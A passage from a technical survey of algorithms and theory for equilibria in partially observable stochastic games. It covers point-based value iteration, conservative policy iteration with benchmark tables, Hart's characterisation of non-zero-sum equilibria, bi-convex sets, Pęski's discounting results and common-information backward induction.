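maximise Σ_{h₂} w(h₂), subject to

w(h₂) ≤ Σ_{s,h₁,a₁} σ(s, h₁, h₂)·d₁(a₁|h₁)·α(s, h₁, a₁) for every h₂ and every α in Γ,

and keeps the best decision rule d₁ found for any of the sets. The occupancy state σ and the hyperplanes are fixed numbers here, so the constraints are linear in d₁.

At the last stage of the first two-column game, player 2's replies, Left and Right, each give a hyperplane. Left's has height 1 for Top in state A and 0 elsewhere, and Right's has height 1 for Bottom in state B and 0 elsewhere. If state A has probability p, the program is to maximise w subject to w ≤ p·d₁(Top|A) and w ≤ (1 − p)·d₁(Bottom|B). Its value is min(p, 1 − p), the correct one-shot value at every prior. Once the algorithm has stored the two hyperplanes, it need not recompute player 2's reply for a new prior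 or decision rule.

### In what sense the update is polynomial

One update takes time polynomial in the numbers of histories, actions, observations, stored sets and hyperplanes. A program with a constraint for each of player 2's deterministic decision rules grows exponentially with the number of histories. The paper's statement that it reduces the update from exponential to polynomial refers to this comparison.

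The 2025 method was already polynomial in the same quantities, and Escudie and colleagues call their gain over it "structural rather than foundational". The new method replaces one large program with a small program for each stored set and a larger one for player 2's half-step. The larger program has about as many constraints as the old one, but does not include a copy of player 1's decision rule for every stored set.

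Neither method solves a game in time polynomial in its number of stages. In Competitive Tiger, each player has about five billion possible histories after nine stages, and the algorithms can handle such games only by merging equivalent histories. Each round also adds up to one stored set per sampled point. Pruning limits this growth but weakens the guarantee, as already described.

### The benchmarks

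The test games are zero-sum versions of standard planning problems. In Adversarial Tiger and Competitive Tiger, one of two rooms hides a treasure and the other a tiger, and players can listen for unreliable clues before opening a door. In Recycling, two robots with limited batteries compete to clean more efficiently. In Broadcast Channel, two nodes compete for a channel that carries one message at a time.

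The next table gives running times in seconds, with the exploitability of the resulting strategy in brackets. "Simultaneous" is the 2025 method.

| Game | Stages | Sequential | Simultaneous | HSVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | 30 (0.00) | 51 (0.00) | Timed out | 181 (0.01) |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 287 (0.02) | 7,648 (0.05) | Timed out | Out of memory |
| Adversarial Tiger | 14 | 1,840 (0.18) | Timed out | Timed out | Out of memory |
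| Broadcast Channel | 4 | 15 (0.00) | 312 (0.01) | Timed out | 4 (0.00) |
| Recycling | 3 | 27 (0.00) | 5 (0.00) | 430 (0.00) | 6 (0.00) |
| Recycling | 10 | 1,616 (0.00) | 23,798 (0.05) | Timed out | Out of memory |
| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 48 (0.02) | 45 (0.02) | 291 (0.00) | 17 (0.00) |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 450 (0.08) | 1,685 (0.06) | Timed out | Out of memory |
| Competitive Tiger | 10 | 847 (0.03) | Timed out | Timed out | Out of memory |

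On ten-stage Adversarial Tiger, the sequential method ran nearly 27 times as fast as the simultaneous one and produced a less exploitable strategy. The game's value is about −1.95, so an exploitability of 0.02 is about 1 per cent of its magnitude.

The sequential method solves smaller programs but has twice as many half-steps to sample and update, so it can take longer in short games. It was slower than the simultaneous method on Recycling with three and four stages, Competitive Tiger with three, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Its strategies were also slightly more exploitable on Competitive Tiger with four, five and seven stages, although the paper states that they were at least as good on all the benchmarks.

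The table counts an HSVI run that times out as a failure, although HSVI can still return bounds. The version of CFR+ tested, which Escudie and colleagues themselves call naive, traverses the full tree and stores its histories separately. A later version that merges equivalent histories did finish ten-stage Adversarial Tiger. The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo CFR, which is designed for trees too large to traverse, so these results do not show whether sampling beliefs works better than sampling play.

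### Conservative policy iteration

PBVI approximates the value over the whole space of occupancy states, although a player needs accurate values only where an opponent could exploit the current strategy. *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) drops the collection of stored sets. Its algorithm, CPI, keeps one strategy for each player and one set of hyperplanes describing what that strategy guarantees from each stage on. This makes its linear program smaller than that of the 2025 method by a factor roughly equal to the number of stored sets.

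An iteration has three steps.

1. Play the two current strategies forward from the start and record the occupancy state at each stage.
2. Working backwards, solve a linear program for each player at each of these occupancy states. The program finds the best decision rule for that stage, assuming that the player's own later rules stay as they are and the opponent replies in the worst way.
3. Mix the new rule into the player's average rule with a small weight, and add a little random exploration.

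The algorithm uses averaging instead of adopting outright a rule that is optimal at the current occupancy state, because that rule may be a poor reply to an opponent who changes an earlier decision. Exploration keeps every action's probability above zero, so no part of the game is left out of the calculation.

The paper proves that the strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1 under several conditions. The mixing weights must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The linear programs must be exact, exploration must cover the game sufficiently, and the updates must follow a continuous process that the proof analyses. The theorem doesn't bound exploitability after a finite number of iterations.

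The proof is weaker than the theorem suggests in two places. It chooses a separate weight for each stage so that a change at a later stage cannot cancel an improvement at an earlier one, but the algorithm uses the same weight at every stage. The proof also assumes that the opponent has a unique best reply, but ties are common in these games because a player who randomises optimally often makes the opponent indifferent between several actions.

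In two-step matching pennies, a tie can leave player 2 with an exploitable strategy. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 cannot improve the guarantee, and player 2's program finds all replies equally good, so it can return heads again and neither strategy changes. The paper argues that its algorithm does not reach such points in practice. For games where players take turns, it also sketches a modified program that takes earlier decisions into account, but tests it only on Kuhn poker.

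The next table shows results for the longer games in the same format. The PBVI column again shows the simultaneous method, and the exploitability figures are approximate.

| Game | Stages | CPI | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 50 | 217 (0.00) | Timed out | 718 (0.03) |
| Broadcast Channel | 10 | 100 (0.01) | 637 (0.01) | 380 (0.02) |
| Broadcast Channel | 100 | 1,920 (0.03) | Timed out | 10,042 (0.20) |
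| Recycling | 10 | 505 (0.07) | 3,232 (0.06) | 1,249 (0.15) |
| Recycling | 100 | 4,180 (0.68) | Timed out | 13,087 (2.00) |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824 (0.24) | 956 (0.18) | 3,901 (0.30) |

CPI can handle many more stages than PBVI, but its strategies are not always less exploitable. On Adversarial Tiger, PBVI took slightly longer and found a less exploitable strategy, which Escudie and colleagues attribute to PBVI's broader coverage of the occupancy states. After 100 stages of Recycling, CPI's exploitability was 0.68, about 14 per cent of the game's value of 4.9.

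The times for CFR+ include measuring exploitability, which requires a separate calculation, while CPI obtains its estimate as a by-product. Without that calculation, CFR+ took 556 seconds on ten-stage Adversarial Tiger, less time than CPI. Pruning accounts for much of CPI's speed. On five-stage Broadcast Channel, CPI took 29 seconds with pruning and 2,176 seconds without it.

The October paper does not compare CPI with the sequential method, and the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. For the simultaneous method on ten-stage Adversarial Tiger, the ICML paper reports 7,648 seconds and an exploitability of 0.05, while the October paper reports 956 seconds and an exploitability of 0.18.

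## Equilibria when the players' interests are not opposed

The methods described so far rely on the minimax theorem, which holds only when one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has separate payoffs, the usual aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. A game can have many such equilibria.

Suppose states A and B are equally likely and only player 1 knows which is true. Both players earn 1 if player 2 plays Left in A or Right in B, and 0 otherwise. The rows don't affect the payoffs, so player 1 can use the first row as a message. This game has at least three equilibria.

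| Player 1's first row | Player 2's later columns | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Top in A, Bottom in B | Left after Top, Right after Bottom | 1 |
| Bottom in A, Top in B | Right after Top, Left after Bottom | 1 |
| Top in both states | Always Left | 1/2 |

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff, and the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without harm. Here the equilibria have different payoffs, and if player 1 uses the first code while player 2 uses the second, both earn 0 at every later stage. Player 2 doesn't see the payoffs and never notices the mismatch. An algorithm therefore can't compute the two strategies separately, and there is no single value to bound from above and below.

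*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) notes that discounted stochastic games with a visible state always have an equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state, but may have several, so hidden information is not the only cause of multiple equilibria.

### Hart's characterisation

If both players know the state, the folk theorem describes the long-run equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game. These payoffs are all the averages of stage payoffs that give each player at least the amount the opponent can hold them to. Each player follows an agreed plan because the opponent would punish any deviation.

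Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, found the counterpart for games in which only player 1 knows the state. The rules are those of Aumann and Maschler's model with long-run average payoffs, except that each state has one matrix for player 1 and another for player 2. An equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff u(k) in each state k and player 2 an expected payoff w. Both players must get enough to make punishment a deterrent:

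Σₖ q(k)u(k) ≥ v(q) for every belief q, and w ≥ vex v₂(p).

Here v is the value of the average game with player 1's payoffs, v₂ is the value to player 2 of the average game with player 2's payoffs, and vex is the convex envelope. Under the first condition, player 2 can use Blackwell's strategy to hold player 1 to at most u(k) in every state k at once. Under the second, player 1 can hold player 2 to at most w by revealing whatever information hurts player 2 most. In a zero-sum game, the first condition implies that player 1's expected payoff is at least cav v(p) and the second implies that it is at most cav v(p), so it must equal cav v(p).

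In the simplest equilibria, player 1 reveals nothing. The players use each pair of row and column with a fixed frequency that is the same in every state. Hart collects the resulting triples (u, w, p) in a set G. If a state has probability zero, its u(k) may be higher than the plan's payoff in that state, which discourages player 1 from playing as if the state were a different one.

In the other equilibria, the players communicate before they settle on such a plan. Hart tracks (u, w, p) during play and shows that its expected next value always equals its current value. At each step, either u or p stays fixed.

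- **Signalling.** Player 1 chooses a row with probabilities that depend on the state, so p changes. The payoffs u stay fixed, because if one of the rows used in state k led to a higher u(k), player 1 would always choose it, and player 2 could not detect the change.
- **A joint lottery.** The players choose a continuation together, so u can change while p stays fixed. For example, each can toss a coin between two actions and adopt one plan if the results match and another if they differ. Neither player can change the odds alone.

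The proof divides each stage into two half-steps. Player 1's move can change the belief but not u. Player 2 doesn't know the state, so player 2's move can't change the belief, though it can change u.

By Hart's theorem, u and w are equilibrium payoffs at p exactly when such a process can start at (u, w, p) and converge to G with probability 1. In Zamir's zero-sum game, one signalling step is enough. The belief moves from 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4, while u stays at (1, 1), the two upper limits that player 2 enforces. Joint lotteries matter only when the players' interests are not opposed.

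### A set that is convex in each coordinate

In a variant of the opening example, player 1 earns 1 whenever player 2 plays Left, in either state. Player 2 still wants Left in A and Right in B. Let p be the probability of A and f the long-run frequency of Left, which is also player 1's payoff.

Without further information, player 2 plays only Right if p is below 1/2 and only Left if p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2, player 2 is indifferent, and any f from 0 to 1 is possible. On a graph of f against p, the equilibria form a step that runs along f = 0 from p = 0 to p = 1/2, rises vertically to f = 1, and then runs along f = 1 to p = 1.

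Every horizontal or vertical line that meets this step meets it in a single segment or point. Aumann and Hart (1986), in *Bi-Convexity and Bi-Martingales*, call such a set bi-convex. In general, the two coordinates can be vectors, such as a belief and a list of payoffs. A set is bi-convex if, whenever either coordinate is fixed, the possible values of the other form a convex set.

The step is not convex as a whole. It contains (0, 0) and (1/2, 1), but not their midpoint (1/4, 1/2). To reach the midpoint, player 1 would start from a prior of 1/4 and send one of two signals, one leading to belief 0 and payoff 0, the other to belief 1/2 and payoff 1. If player 1 could commit to this lottery, it would earn 1/2. Without commitment, player 1 would always send the signal with the higher payoff, so player 2 would learn nothing and play Right.

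Longer communication doesn't help either, because player 1's payoff in this game doesn't depend on the state. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) recounts a result of Lipnowski and Ravid that, for such payoffs, any equilibrium payoff the informed player can get from a long exchange of messages can also be achieved with a single round.

### Why the set is hard to compute

In general, the length of the communication matters. One step of averaging is enough for an ordinary convex hull, but Aumann and Hart construct a staircase of points whose nth corner takes n − 1 steps to reach, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every set.

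The second example is a set of four points: (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). No two share a coordinate, so no single step can combine them and the set is already bi-convex. Yet a process that changes one coordinate at a time can start outside the set and end in it with probability 1.

| Current point | Stop here with probability 1/2 | Otherwise move here |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
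| (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Each row of the table keeps the average unchanged. The chance that the process is still moving after n steps is 2⁻ⁿ. Starting from (1/3, 1/3), the process ends at the four points with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

A fixed limit on the number of steps would make this impossible, because the last step would have to combine points of the set that share a coordinate, and no two of them do. An algorithm that starts with the four points and adds everything reachable in one more step would find no new points and stop immediately.

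Working from the outside is also difficult. To show that a point lies outside a closed convex set, one linear function is enough, and this fact lies behind the planes that bounded cav v from above. Functions that are linear in each coordinate separately are not enough for bi-convex sets. Take the points (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1, 1). Their smallest bi-convex set adds only the two segments from (0, 0) along the axes, so it does not contain (1/4, 1/4). But every function g that is linear in each coordinate satisfies

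16·g(1/4, 1/4) = 3·g(0, 0) + 6·g(1/2, 0) + 6·g(0, 1/2) + g(1, 1).

A linear function's value at (1/4, 1/4) is a weighted average of its values at the four points, so it can't separate that point from them. Aumann and Hart instead use functions that are convex in each coordinate, and their method may require infinitely many rounds of separation. A solver therefore has no finite list of linear constraints to use.

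Some models avoid the problem. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021), two partly informed parties take turns disclosing information, and each message replaces the speaker's payoff function with its concave envelope in that speaker's own coordinate. The paper computes these envelopes exactly, using rational numbers and no grid.

### Pęski's geometric rules

With discounting, players can do without unlimited rounds of communication. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) considers two states and two players with the same discount rate. Player 2's payoffs do not depend on the state, so the state matters to player 2 only through player 1's behaviour. As the players become more patient, equilibria in which player 1 reveals information in a bounded number of stages approximate every equilibrium payoff arbitrarily well.

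The limiting payoffs form the smallest family of closed sets F(p), one for each belief p, that satisfies three rules. A point in F(p) consists of w and player 1's payoffs u in the two states.

1. If player 2 is certain of the state, F(p) includes every feasible payoff that the threat of punishment can support and that gives player 1 no reason to imitate the other state's behaviour.
2. If F contains points with the same u at two beliefs, it contains the corresponding average at every belief between them. This rule describes a signal.
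3. At any other belief, F(p) includes every average of its own points and the payoffs of non-revealing play, provided that the threat of punishment can support the result.

Non-revealing play appears in the third rule because, with discounting, the stages before the next signal count towards the total.

The theorem requires a full-dimensionality condition. At least one pair of payoffs u must lie in the interior of the set from the first rule both when player 2 is certain of one state and when player 2 is certain of the other. This leaves room to adjust future rewards and punishments. To prove that the rules give every equilibrium payoff, Pęski bounds the payoffs over every interval of beliefs with functions that are linear in the belief and in u separately. These functions are enough here, although they were too weak in Aumann and Hart's example.

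Shalev and Koren showed in the 1990s that if player 2's payoffs don't depend on the state and the players care only about long-run averages, every equilibrium payoff can be reached in an equilibrium where player 1 reveals the state at the start. Discounting usually adds equilibria, because player 2 may accept a loss now for a reward that comes only in one state. With long-run averages, player 2 would eventually learn that the reward was not coming and stop accepting the loss.

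Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (2014) gives an algorithm for finding all equilibrium payoffs in a broader class of games, including many with several informed players. Each player's payoffs must depend only on that player's information. The game must also have an open set of belief-free equilibria, whose strategies stay optimal whatever the players believe about each other's information. Both of Pęski's results concern the limit of very patient players, so they do not bound the error at a given discount rate.

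The result can change sharply if the players are not equally patient. *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* (Cripps and Thomas, 2003) shows that when player 1 is far more patient than player 2, even a small probability of another state can make the set of equilibrium payoffs jump. Rounding that probability to zero on a belief grid could therefore give a very different set of payoffs.

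### Working backwards from common information

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) computes an equilibrium directly for games with finitely many stages. In these games, both players may have private information, and their actions may change the state.

The method uses the same virtual players as the zero-sum virtual games. These players see only the common information and choose decision rules for the real players. As before, π is the joint distribution of the state and the private information, given the common information.

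1. At the last stage, treat each possible π as a one-stage Bayesian game. Chance draws the state and the private information from π, and each player acts on their own part. Find an equilibrium and record each player's expected payoff Vᵢ(π).
2. One stage earlier, add Vᵢ(π′) to each player's stage payoff, where π′ is the distribution after the next public news z. Solve the resulting one-stage games.
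3. Repeat until the first stage.

Nayyar and colleagues call the result a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium. One always exists if the players can randomise.

The method assumes that beliefs do not depend on strategies. Normally, the next distribution is π′ = F(π, d₁, d₂, z), where π is the current distribution, d₁ and d₂ are the players' decision rules, and z is the news that arrives. The assumption reduces this to π′ = F(π, z). The decision rules can still affect which news arrives, but not what the players infer from it.

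This assumption removes the coupling that made the earlier problems difficult. For each z, Vᵢ(π′) is now a fixed number, and the rules affect only the probability of z, which is linear in each player's own rule. Each player can therefore choose the best action separately for each piece of private information. Without the assumption, what others can infer from an action depends on what the player would have done with other information, so the player has to choose the whole rule at once.

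Deviations also cause a difficulty, because if player 2 secretly changes rules, player 1 continues to compute π from the old ones. Player 2 knows both the true distribution and player 1's mistaken one, and player 2's best reply may depend on both. When it does, π alone is not enough to describe the game.

### When beliefs are independent of strategies

The assumption holds if the players share all observations and actions with a delay of one stage. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, the state is 0 or 1. Player 1 sees it, and player 2 sees a signal of it that is wrong with probability 1/3. Each player then chooses 0 or 1, and the next state depends on the current one and on whether the choices match. By the next stage, the old state is public, so player 1's action reveals nothing more about it. After the first stage, π can take only three values, however long the game lasts.

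Both players minimise costs in this example. With two stages, they can both choose 1 at the last stage, where player 1's cost is then the probability that the state is 1 and player 2's cost is zero. At the first stage, player 2 plays the opposite of the signal. If the state is 1, both actions have the same expected immediate cost of 1/3 for player 1, so player 1 chooses 0, which makes a match more likely and reduces the expected future cost from 0.567 to 0.533.

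A delay of two stages violates the assumption. An observation that is still private then guides an action that has already changed the state, so beliefs about the current state depend on the decision rules. Aumann and Maschler's game also violates it, even though the state never changes, because what player 1's choice of row reveals depends on player 1's strategy. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews this method and states that the assumption "eliminates signaling incentives". The assumption therefore excludes the signalling in Hart's equilibria.

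When the assumption holds, the method can save a lot of computation, because the number of pure strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages, while the number of one-stage games grows at most exponentially. In the example, there are three per stage. But each one-stage game can have several equilibria, and the choice among them changes the payoffs at earlier stages. The method finds one equilibrium for each series of choices, not the whole set.

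### What approximation can guarantee

The usual goal of approximation is again an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, its payoff is within ε of the value, but in other games we cannot infer the payoffs of other equilibria from it.

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) replace the common information with a compressed version and solve the resulting games backwards. They assume that beliefs are independent of strategies and that observations are informative enough about the state. For several patterns of information sharing, their algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time if the game is zero-sum or the players have the same payoff. For other games, it guarantees only an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

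In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends actions, and no player gains by disobeying. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. Both are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because their conditions are linear in the joint probabilities of the recommendations. In the opening example, a mediator could prevent the mismatch by tossing a coin and telling both players which code to use.

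A mediator can also replace Hart's long communication. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* describes Forges's theorem on games where the players exchange messages for many rounds before player 2 acts. The correlated equilibria of such a game have the same payoffs as the equilibria of a one-round game where player 1 reports the state to a mediator, who then recommends an action to player 2.

Let μ(j|k) be the probability that the mediator recommends column j after the report k, and let U(k, j) and W(k, j) be the two players' payoffs. The conditions are

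Σⱼ μ(j|k)U(k, j) ≥ Σⱼ μ(j|k′)U(k, j) for all states k and k′,

Σₖ p(k)μ(j|k)·[W(k, j) − W(k, j′)] ≥ 0 for all columns j and j′.

The first condition makes player 1 honest and the second makes player 2 obedient. Both are linear in μ, so a linear program can find an equilibrium that maximizes either player's payoff or any weighted sum of the two. In the game where player 1 always wants Left, player 1 is honest only if the mediator recommends Left with the same probability f in both states. At p = 1/4, obedience then requires f/4 ≥ 3f/4, so f = 0 and the mediator cannot help player 1.

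Recent work also addresses games in which beliefs do depend on strategies. In these games, beliefs must be computed forwards from the first stage and strategies backwards from the last. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* computes both together for games with linear dynamics, quadratic payoffs and Gaussian noise, but its two-player game is zero-sum.
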